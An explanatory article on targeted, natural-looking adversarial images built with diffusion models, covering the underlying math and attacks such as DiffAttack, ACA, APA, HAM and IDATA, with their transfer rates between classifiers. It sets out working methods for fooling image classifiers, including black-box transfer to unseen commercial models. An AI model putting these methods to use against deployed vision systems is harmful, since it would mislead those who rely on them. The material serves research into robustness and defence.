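# Targeted adversarial images made with diffusion models, and how well they transfer between classifiers

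## What is a natural-looking targeted adversarial image, and what does it mean for it to transfer?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial image is a picture designed to make a classifier label it wrongly while people still see what it shows. The classic method starts from a photograph and changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Since 2023, researchers have also used diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, to make adversarial images that differ much more from any one photograph but still look ordinary.

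In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate an image from the prompt "tiger". During generation, they used the gradients of a separate classifier, ResNet-50, to push the image toward the ImageNet class "toilet paper". If the attack works, people see a tiger and ResNet-50 outputs "toilet paper". Success on ResNet-50 is unsurprising because the attack used its gradients, but it is less obvious what other classifiers will output. Collins and colleagues tested the images on Inception-v3, the large vision transformer ViT-H and two networks specially trained to resist attacks. The scores they report include a third class, "tiger cat", which would be an error but not the one the attacker chose.

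### Surrogates, victims and two ways to count success

In this example ResNet-50 is the *surrogate model*, the classifier whose gradients the attacker uses to make the image. The classifier on which someone then tests the image is the *victim model*. In a *white-box* test the victim is the surrogate itself, and in a *black-box* test it is a model whose gradients the attacker does not have. An image *transfers* when it succeeds on a victim other than the surrogate. (Some of the literature, including the survey by Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, uses "target model" for the victim, which has nothing to do with the target class.)

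Transfer matters because an attacker often can't see inside the target system. The attacker can still train a model on similar data, make adversarial images against that model, and hope they also fool the target. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report of a contest between attackers and defenders, the share of images that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset.

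Write $y$ for the true class, the one people see, and $f(x)$ for the label that the victim gives to image $x$. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if $f(x) \neq y$. A *targeted* attack fixes a wrong class $\tilde y$ and succeeds only if $f(x) = \tilde y$. For $N$ images this gives two measures:

$$\text{target hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = \tilde y_i], \qquad \text{misclassification rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

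Every target hit is also a misclassification, so the target hit rate can't exceed the misclassification rate. Papers differ in which images they count in $N$. Gu and colleagues count only images that fooled the surrogate, which raises the rate whenever images that fail to fool the surrogate also tend to fail on other classifiers. For targeted attacks, many papers report only the misclassification rate.

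### Why one class out of 1,000 is hard to hit

Untargeted transfer rates can be much higher than targeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and manually chose a target class for each that was far from the true one in meaning. They optimised the pixels against one network, the surrogate, and tested the result on the other four. The changes were fairly large, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The other networks misclassified 61% to 95% of the untargeted images. The surrogate assigned every targeted image to its target class, but the other networks did so for 0% to 4%.

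Part of the reason is that, with 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as an error and only one counts as a hit. But an attacker doesn't pick labels at random, so this can't be the full explanation, and Liu and colleagues also looked at the geometry. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the label each of five networks gave to altered versions of it on a plane, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. All five networks kept the right label only in a small central region, and the borders of that region were nearly the same for each network. An untargeted attack only needs to leave this region, and a step that does so for one network therefore usually does so for the others.

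Outside the region the networks disagreed, and far from the original image even the three ResNets gave different labels. No network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so for most target classes the plane held no successful image. The gradients of different networks were also almost orthogonal, so a direction that leads to "toilet paper" in one network is unlikely to lead there in another. These maps are slices through a very high-dimensional space, and Liu and colleagues offer them only as a partial explanation.

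Optimising against several surrogates at once did help. With four networks as surrogates, the target hit rate on the fifth rose to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50). These images had larger changes, about 30 on the same scale, but larger changes had not helped with a single surrogate, so their size probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service with an unknown model and its own list of labels. Of the 100 targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels irrelevant to the true class, while 2% received a label close to the target. For images made with multiple surrogates, the figures were 76% and 18%. Liu and colleagues judged closeness by eye because the label lists did not match, but the VGG-16 results still show that a set of targeted images can cause wrong labels far more often than it produces the intended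 ones.

### Pixel-limited, unrestricted and natural adversarial images

None of this yet requires the image to look natural. The older way to guarantee that people still see the true class is to stay very close to a photograph they have already labelled. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put this formally. Let $o(x)$ be the label a person would give, $\mathcal{T}$ a set of labelled photographs and $r$ a small number. A *pixel-limited* adversarial image is then any member of

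$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{pixel}} = \{x : \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le r,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The norm is most often the largest change to any single colour value, with a limit such as 16/255. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats three steps. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, uses the gradient's sign to move every colour value a small fixed amount (for a targeted attack, in the direction that makes $\tilde y$ more likely), and clips any total change above $r$ back to $r$.

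An *unrestricted* adversarial image drops the photograph and the limit. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people, then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{unrestricted}} = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}.$$

The condition $x \in \mathcal{O}$ excludes patterns of noise that a classifier labels with high confidence, which might otherwise count as adversarial images. In the targeted version, $o(x) = y$ and $f(x) = \tilde y$. A small limit on pixel changes preserves the true class by construction, but without that limit, someone has to check that people really see $y$.

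A *natural* adversarial image is an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong. It meets the same condition, with $x$ drawn from real photographs. Collins and colleagues give examples from ImageNet-A, a collection of such photographs, in which ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow and a snail as a cockroach. They mapped the gradient for the wrong class and found it strongest on the bus and the snow in the first image, and on the snail and its shadow in the second. They conclude that the network had learned to use the surroundings as a shortcut to the label.

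Collins and colleagues also describe the three sets as nested, with natural errors inside the pixel-limited set and that set inside the unrestricted one. This is true under their definition, which counts a change of zero as a pixel-limited attack, but not under Song and colleagues' stricter one, which requires the classifier to label the starting photograph correctly. The tiger labeled "toilet paper" is neither a photograph nor a small change to one. Calling it natural-looking means claiming that it resembles photographs, and that claim depends on the diffusion model.

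### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model generates images by learning to undo noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), a fixed *forward process* takes an image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\, \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

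where the small numbers $\beta_t$ form a schedule. There is no need to run the steps one by one. After two steps the image carries the factor $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}$, and the two independent noises add up to a variance of $(1-\beta_2)\beta_1 + \beta_2$, which equals $1-(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) repeats this argument up to step $t$ and obtains, with $\bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$,

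$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls toward zero and $x_T$ is almost pure noise.

The *reverse process* is what the model has to learn. During training a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ sees a noisy image and tries to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in it, with the squared error as its loss. Many clean images could have led to the same $x_t$, so the best possible prediction is the average noise given $x_t$. That average also gives the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which points toward more probable ones:

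$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

We can see why by starting with a single clean image $x_0$. The log-density of $x_t$ given $x_0$ is $-\|x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}x_0\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $x_t$ is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Averaging this gradient over the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ replaces $\epsilon$ with the network's prediction.

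The same prediction yields an estimate of the clean image at any moment during generation. One solves the forward equation for $x_0$ and puts in the predicted noise:

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big[x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big[x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)\Big].$$

This is *Tweedie's formula*. The result is the mean of all clean images compatible with $x_t$, as *Restoration-Degradation Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2023) explains for a slightly different noise process. This mean is blurry early in generation and sharpens as the noise falls. Attacks rely on the formula because an off-the-shelf surrogate was not trained on heavily noisy images. Collins and colleagues therefore give the surrogate $\hat x_0(x_t)$ instead of $x_t$ and backpropagate the gradient through the formula.

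Generation starts from random noise $x_T$ and works down to $x_0$. Many attacks use the sampler from *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), DDIM for short. Each of its steps estimates the clean image and then adds back the right amount of noise for the next, less noisy level. *DIA* (2025) writes the update with an optional fresh noise term of size $\sigma_t$. With $\sigma_t = 0$ it becomes

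$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

No chance enters after the first draw of $x_T$, so one starting noise always leads to one image. It also means that the process can run backwards. *DDIM inversion* starts from a real photograph $x_0$ and climbs toward noise:

$$x_{t+1} \approx \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

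Denoising the resulting $x_T$ then approximately recovers the photograph. Each inversion step is approximate because an exact one would need the noise prediction at $x_{t+1}$, and $x_{t+1}$ is what the step is trying to compute. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) notes that these errors accumulate across steps and make the reconstruction imperfect. Any attack that begins by inverting a photograph therefore has this error even before it makes any deliberate changes.

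Working on full-size pixels is slow, so Stable Diffusion and similar systems are *latent* diffusion models. An encoder $E$ compresses the image into a smaller array called the latent code, $z_0 = E(x_0)$. All the noising and denoising happens on $z_t$, and a decoder $D$ turns the final code into pixels. Every formula above holds with $z$ in place of $x$. But a classifier takes pixels as input, so the clean estimate for an attack is $D(\hat z_0(z_t))$, and the surrogate's gradient has to pass back through the decoder to reach $z_t$.

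### Steering generation toward a class

So far the model produces any plausible image. To get a tiger one needs samples from $p(x_t \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule shows what to add. Since $p(x_t \mid y) = p(y \mid x_t)\,p(x_t)/p(y)$, and $p(y)$ does not depend on $x_t$, taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

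The first term is the score that the diffusion model already provides. The second is the gradient of a classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this *classifier guidance* in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), with a factor $s$ on the classifier term to set its strength. In terms of predicted noise, the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t).$$

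For samplers that add fresh noise at each step, *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) derives the rule differently, by approximating the classifier's log-probability as linear near the current image. The guided step is then still Gaussian, with its mean shifted by the step's variance times the classifier gradient. Some attacks use this form, so their equations have a factor of $\sigma_t^2$ where others have $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

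According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), classifier guidance requires a classifier trained separately on noisy images, and stronger guidance makes the samples less varied. The samples also depend on which classifier is used. In a toy experiment in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), on one-dimensional data with clusters near −1 and +1, guidance drove samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, and different classifiers produced entirely different paths. If the same holds for real images, an image made with one surrogate's gradient will reflect that surrogate's quirks, which would make it less likely to transfer to other classifiers.

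*Classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), removes the separate classifier. One trains the noise predictor both with the class as an extra input, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$, and without it. Bayes' rule, rearranged, then supplies an implicit classifier:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

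Putting this into the guidance rule with a weight $\omega$ gives

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big].$$

With $\omega = 0$ the class has no effect, $\omega = 1$ gives the plain conditional model, and larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes class $y$ from images in general. In Stable Diffusion $y$ is a text prompt, so the word "tiger" can be used instead of a class number. Collins and colleagues use $\omega = 7.5$ and note that for $\omega$ above 1 the samples no longer follow the distribution that the forward process defines. Such values are used because they give good results, but there is no convergence guarantee.

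Ho and Salimans were also motivated by the observation that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier, because it pushes the image in whatever direction raises the classifier's score. This made them question quality scores that themselves depend on classifiers. An attacker can exploit the same property by using classifier-free guidance to keep the image in the true class $y$ while a surrogate's gradient pushes it toward $\tilde y$.

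### From GANs to diffusion models

The idea of generating adversarial images from scratch is older than diffusion models. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $g$ turns a random vector $z$ and a class $y$ into an image in a single pass. They searched for a $z$ that minimises

$$-\log p_f(\tilde y \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \kappa,\, 0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

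Here $p_f$ is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the target. The second term keeps each of the $m$ entries of $z$ within about $\kappa$ of a random starting vector $z^0$, so that the search does not always end at the same picture. The third term uses a separate classifier $c$ to check that the image still belongs to $y$.

*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that agreement from $c$ does not ensure that a picture looks realistic to people. Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote. They counted an attack as successful if the workers saw the true class while the attacked network output the target. Against networks with adversarial training (training on pixel-limited attacks), they reported success on 85.2% of handwritten digits, 84.2% of house numbers and 91.1% of faces. When workers were asked to tell generated digits from real ones, they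 were right 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 92.9% of the time for pixel-limited images with enough distortion to match the attack's success rate.

Transfer was weaker. Song and colleagues tested the digits that workers had confirmed on five other classifiers, which misclassified 4.9% to 22.9% of them. Adding a layer of optimised pixel noise raised the range to 15.1–37.0%. They did not report how often those classifiers chose the target class, although the attack was targeted and there were only ten classes.

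GANs were harder to use on ImageNet. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) fine-tunes BigGAN, a large ImageNet generator, and shows successful targeted attacks on the classifier ResNet-152, with targets such as "slug" and "church". But Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that the approach has a built-in weakness, because a GAN generator is trained on random vectors from a normal distribution, while an attack feeds it vectors shifted by a classifier's gradient. Since $z$ has few dimensions and the generator is very sensitive to it, the result is often a distorted picture or a *flipped-class image*, in which people see the target class instead of the true one. Song and colleagues' penalty on leaving $z^0$ limits the shift but cannot remove it. A diffusion model spreads the same change over many small steps, and each later denoising step can repair some of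 the damage.

Several groups moved to diffusion models in 2023. Two works from that summer set targets, although Dai and colleagues, who also did so, described the existing diffusion attacks as all untargeted. *AdjointDPM* (2023) generated an image, checked that ResNet-50 classified it correctly, and then sent gradients back through the whole sampling process to move ResNet-50's output to a chosen class. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) fine-tuned a diffusion model on a single given image, so that samples would be variations on it, and multiplied the model's distribution by one that favours images a surrogate assigns to the target class.

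## How can a real photograph be altered through a diffusion model's latent code?

The tiger that a classifier calls "toilet paper" does not have to start as random noise. An attacker can also take an ordinary photograph of a tiger and alter it through its latent code. DDIM inversion carries the encoded photograph $z_0$ through $\tau$ steps toward noise. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the resulting code $z_\tau$, denoises, decodes, and runs the surrogate on the image. The surrogate's gradient gives the direction in which to adjust $\delta$, and the attacker repeats the loop, often 10 to 30 times. If $R_\tau$ stands for the $\tau$ denoising steps, the altered image is

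$$x_\delta = D\big(R_\tau(z_\tau + \delta)\big).$$

When the attack edits the latent code, the remaining denoising steps can repair some of the damage, so the change tends to show up as slightly different stripes instead of the speckle that a direct change to the pixels would leave. Early denoising steps set the layout and later ones fill in detail, so a small $\tau$ mostly leaves the tiger's outline alone. A large $\tau$ lets the attack change more of the image, but the result may no longer look like the same animal.

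### The objective with and without a target

Let $p_s(k \mid x)$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$, and let $d$ measure how far the new image is from the photograph. The untargeted attack lowers the probability of the true class:

$$\max_\delta \; -\log p_s(y \mid x_\delta) - \lambda\, d(x_\delta, x).$$

The targeted attack raises the probability of the target class:

$$\min_\delta \; -\log p_s(\tilde y \mid x_\delta) + \lambda\, d(x_\delta, x).$$

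The targeted and untargeted attacks differ in only one term, but that term changes which class the image moves toward. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. The untargeted gradient pushes the score of every wrong class $k$ up with weight $p_s(k \mid x)$, and the targeted one pushes the score of the target class $\tilde y$ up with weight $1 - p_s(\tilde y \mid x)$. Suppose the surrogate gives the photograph 0.90 for "tiger", 0.09 for "tiger cat" and 0.00001 for "toilet paper". The untargeted attack then puts most of its upward push on "tiger cat", which was already the most probable wrong class. The attack targeting "toilet paper" pushes that score up with weight close to 1 and pushes "tiger cat" down. It also can't stop when the label first changes, because the first wrong label is probably not the target.

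### DiffAttack

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, built an attack of this kind on Stable Diffusion and called it DiffAttack. It uses a schedule of 20 DDIM steps and inverts the photograph through only 5 of them. The prompt during denoising is the name of the true class. Over 30 rounds, the attack minimises a sum of three terms:

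$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \log p_s(y \mid x_\delta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(\bar A) + \gamma\, \|S - S^{\text{fix}}\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the untargeted objective from above. The second uses the noise predictor's *cross-attention* layers, which compare each location of the latent code with each word of the prompt. Averaging the attention for the word "tiger" over the denoising steps gives a map $\bar A$, which is normally strong on the animal and weak elsewhere. Minimising the map's variance spreads the attention evenly, so that no part of the picture stands out as the tiger. Chen and colleagues reason that Stable Diffusion has learned to recognise objects in order to draw them, so it can serve as a second surrogate, and an image that disrupts its recognition may also fool other classifiers.

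The third term preserves the photograph's content. *Self-attention* layers compare locations in the latent code with each other, and the resulting maps $S$ capture the scene's structure. The term keeps these maps close to $S^{\text{fix}}$, the maps from denoising the unaltered $z_\tau$. Before the attack begins, Chen and colleagues also tune the embedding of the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance uses for its unconditional prediction, so that the model reconstructs the photograph closely.

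The DiffAttack experiments used a set of 1,000 ImageNet images that most later papers also use. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten other networks misclassified 60.8% of the altered images on average, compared with about 11% of the original photographs. The best of five pixel-limited attacks, with a limit of 16/255, reached 59.1%. Although these averages are close, the pixel-limited attack did better on VGG-19, a convolutional network like the surrogate (90.8% misclassified against 75.6%), and DiffAttack did better on the transformer ViT-B (51.2% against 36.1%). DiffAttack was clearly ahead with VGG-19 as the surrogate (61.8% against 51.0%), but with Inception-v3 it reached 34.6%, while the pixel-limited attack PI-FGSM reached 41.6%.

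DiffAttack's images also scored better on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the FID was 62.6 for DiffAttack, 79.8 for the best pixel-limited attack and 57.8 for the original photographs. Much of this depends on DiffAttack's structure controls. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing them raised the misclassification rate from 61.8% to 74.5% and the FID from 63.9 to 96.2. A combination of several pixel-limited techniques reached 73.8% at an FID of 104.5. A fair comparison therefore has to hold visible damage roughly constant, and DiffAttack then has a small advantage.

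The attention term adds little to transfer. In an ablation with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the black-box misclassification rate was 25.5% when the attack changed pixels directly, 33.5% when it changed the latent code without the attention term, and 34.6% with the term added. Most of the gain therefore comes from the latent code, the prompt and the denoising. Altering the text embedding instead of the latent code fooled the surrogate about equally well but barely transferred, with a black-box misclassification rate of 19.9%.

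Chen and colleagues also emphasise resistance to purification, a defence that adds noise to an input and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. The defence restored 13.9 percentage points of accuracy against DiffAttack, less than against any other attack they tried. But DiffAttack had fooled the classifier less often before purification. After purification, Inception-v3 still misclassified 72.2% of DiffAttack's images, compared with 78.5% of PI-FGSM's.

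### ACA

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), from a different group, introduced Adversarial Content Attack (ACA). ACA inverts the photograph through all 50 steps, compared with 5 in DiffAttack, and changes the code at the noisiest point. This allows larger changes to shape, texture and colour but makes the photograph harder to reconstruct accurately.

The first stage, *image latent mapping*, deals with reconstruction. A captioning model writes a prompt $C$ for the photograph. DDIM inversion with guidance weight $\omega = 1$ then produces a series of reference codes $z_0^*, \dots, z_T^*$. Generation uses $\omega = 7.5$, however, which amplifies the small errors of the inversion. ACA therefore fits a separate embedding $\varnothing_t$ of the empty prompt for each step, so that the denoised code lands back on the reference path:

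$$\min_{\varnothing_t} \big\| z_{t-1}^* - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, t, C, \varnothing_t) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the code that the previous, noisier step produced. Reconstruction alone raised the average classification error across ten networks only slightly, from 6.8% to 7.4%.

The second stage, *adversarial latent optimisation*, freezes the prompt and the fitted embeddings and searches for a change $\delta$ to $z_T$. It is close to projected gradient descent with momentum, moved from pixels to the latent code. In round $k$ the attack computes

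$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T} L}{\|\nabla_{z_T} L\|_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1} + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big),$$

where $L$ rewards misclassification and penalises distance from the photograph. The projection $\Pi_\kappa$ keeps every entry of $\delta$ within 0.1, the step size $\eta$ is 0.04, and ten rounds suffice. The limit applies to the latent code only, so it puts no bound on how much a pixel can change.

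Chen and colleagues compared ACA with eight other unrestricted attacks, mostly ones that recolour or retexture a photograph. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, nine other networks misclassified 59.5% of ACA's images on average. The next best attack, a recolouring method called Natural Color Fool (NCF), averaged 41.9%. ACA's advantage again came mainly from transfer between architectures. NCF did slightly better on MobileNet-v2, another convolutional network, but on the transformer Swin-B the misclassification rates were 51.9% for ACA and 19.8% for NCF.

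It is less clear how well ACA preserves what the original photograph shows. Chen and colleagues measured quality with metrics that don't compare an image with its original, and ACA's images scored higher than the untouched photographs. High scores suggest that the images are attractive, but they are weak evidence that the content is unchanged. Chen and colleagues also show cases in which the main subject changed, and they suspect that the automatic captions described those photographs badly.

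### The memory cost of differentiating through denoising

Computing the gradient with respect to $\delta$ requires backpropagating through every denoising step. Each step runs a large network, and ordinary backpropagation stores that network's intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Chen and colleagues measured 14.1 GB of memory use for DiffAttack on a single 224×224-pixel image, while a basic pixel-limited attack needed 0.3 GB.

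As an illustration, suppose that the models themselves occupy 6 GB and that each denoising step adds 1.6 GB of stored values. Five steps then need $6 + 5 \times 1.6 = 14$ GB, and a graphics card with 24 GB can handle at most 11 steps. ACA's 50 steps would need 86 GB, more than even a large data-centre card with 80 GB can hold. There are two ways around this, and in the example they would cost:

| Method | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Gradient |
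|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every step | 14 GB | 38 GB | 86 GB | exact |
| Checkpointing | 7.6 GB | 7.6 GB | 7.6 GB | exact |
| Skip gradient | 6 GB | 6 GB | 6 GB | approximate |

ACA uses the *skip gradient*, which solves the forward equation for the clean code $z_0$ and treats the noise in it as a constant. The derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_T$ is then $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, about 14.58 in Stable Diffusion, and nothing from the denoising steps has to stay in memory. But the noise is the network's prediction and depends on $z_T$, so this shortcut ignores everything the diffusion model does with the change. The factor of 14.58 also has no effect, because ACA divides each gradient by its own size. In practice, ACA takes the gradient at the finished code and applies it unaltered to the noisy one, and it is a little surprising that this works as well as it does.

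*Gradient checkpointing* stores only the small latent code at the start of each step. During the backward pass it recomputes one step at a time, so every step runs forward twice. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, tried both the skip gradient and checkpointing in their attack, APA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the black-box misclassification rate was 75.3% with the skip gradient and 88.0% with checkpointing. They attribute the difference to the more precise gradient. That is plausible, but the checkpointing version also inverted through 10 steps instead of 50, and a separate test found that going beyond 10 steps weakened it. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

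A third solution removes the need to store the codes at all. In Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, the attack carries two copies of the latent code, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and updates them in turn:

$$u^x = a_t z^x + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y), \qquad u^y = a_t z^y + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x).$$

This step has an exact inverse, unlike an ordinary DDIM step. Given $u^x$ and $u^y$, one can compute $\epsilon_\theta(u^x)$, solve the second equation for $z^y$, and then solve the first for $z^x$. After each update, a mixing step, also invertible, combines the two copies. The backward pass can therefore rebuild each earlier state as needed. In an ablation, this cut peak memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB, while the black-box misclassification rate barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.3%. The ablation does not include checkpointing, which would also have stopped the growth in memory.

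Pan and colleagues had the computing resources to go further back through the diffusion process, but they settled on 20 of 50 steps. At 24 steps, the images exceeded their limit of 0.14 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

### Attack strength against similarity

Both 2023 attacks use a single loss to keep the image close to the photograph and make the classifier err. The optimiser can therefore strengthen the attack by sacrificing likeness, which Jiang and colleagues compare to *reward hacking*, scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. APA, short for Adversary Preferences Alignment, separates the two goals. The first stage fine-tunes the diffusion model on the one photograph through LoRA, a small set of extra weights, until the model tends to reproduce that photograph even from disturbed noise. The second stage optimises only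 the attack. It allows changes of up to 0.4 per latent entry, four times ACA's limit, and relies on the fine-tuned model to keep the image close to the photograph.

The second stage also uses two techniques to improve transfer. During the last ten denoising steps, the attack uses the surrogate's gradient to adjust the noise prediction directly. It also decodes the clean-image estimates from intermediate steps, blends them with the final image and averages the surrogate's gradient over the blends, which optimizes $\delta$ for several versions of the picture. With the skip gradient but neither technique, the black-box misclassification rate was 48.3%, below ACA's 59.5% in the same test. Adding only the noise adjustment raised the rate to 54.9%, adding only the blending raised it to 62.4%, and adding both raised it to 75.3%. The images were also more similar to the originals than ACA's were,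 with an LPIPS of 0.25 against 0.37.

APA has a second version that changes the prompt embedding and leaves the latent code unchanged. It reached 62.1% with an LPIPS of only 0.09, better than ACA on both measures. DiffAttack's text changes had hardly transferred, but given APA's result, that is probably not true of text-based attacks in general.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, see a different cause for lost likeness. The earlier attacks give the code one push and then let the denoising run without correction. Wang and colleagues compared the noise predictions on the clean and the attacked path and found that they drift apart as the steps go on. Their attack, HAM, changes the latent at every step. It starts 12 steps back, and at each step $t$ it simulates the rest of the denoising to get a gradient $g_t$. From this it removes the part that points along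 the predicted noise:

$$\Pi(g_t) = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot \epsilon_\theta}{\|\epsilon_\theta\|_2^2}\,\epsilon_\theta.$$

The idea is that the predicted noise points away from realistic codes, so a step at right angles to it should disturb the denoising less. HAM then takes a signed step, smaller where less noise remains, and rescales the new code so that each channel has the same mean and standard deviation as the clean code $z_t^*$ at that point:

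$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z_t^*) + \sigma(z_t^*)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}.$$

It also drops the text prompt and passes the code through the self-attention layers twice. In the ablation, this improved image quality but not transfer.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, other networks misclassified 66.6% of HAM's images on average, compared with 60.4% for DiffAttack and 63.9% for ACA. The improvement of "10-20%" that the abstract mentions is relative, so with ResNet-50 it comes to about six percentage points. The largest gain over DiffAttack came with Inception-v3, 56.1% against 34.5%, but ACA reached 62.3% there. HAM's images stayed much closer to the originals than ACA's, with an LPIPS of about 0.20 against more than 0.7. (Jiang and colleagues measured 0.37 for ACA, so LPIPS values are hard to compare between papers.)

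Pan and colleagues' IDATA limits the damage by splitting the latent code into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform and applying $\delta$ only to the coarse ones. They argue that coarse changes should look better and transfer better. In their ablation, the images did look better, with LPIPS falling from 0.159 to 0.138, but the misclassification rate also fell, from 67.3% to 65.0%. Overall, IDATA's lead is modest. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its black-box misclassification rate was 62.7%, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack.

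An attack can also change only part of the picture. Chen and colleagues tried this with DiffAttack, using the cross-attention map as a mask so that only the object changed. The images looked better, but with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the misclassification rate dropped from 34.6% to between 23% and 27%. Chen and colleagues suspect that classifiers also rely on the background. Zhao, Liang and colleagues later used a mask in *ObjectAdv*, which keeps the original image's latent code and attention maps outside the mask and smooths the edge between the two regions.

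ObjectAdv also switches prompts halfway. For a photograph of a lorikeet, the early denoising steps use the correct name and determine the bird's shape. The last five steps, where the attack happens, use the name of a similar class, such as a cockatoo. In Zhao and colleagues' example, using the similar class's name too early deformed the bird, and using the correct name throughout made the attack fail.

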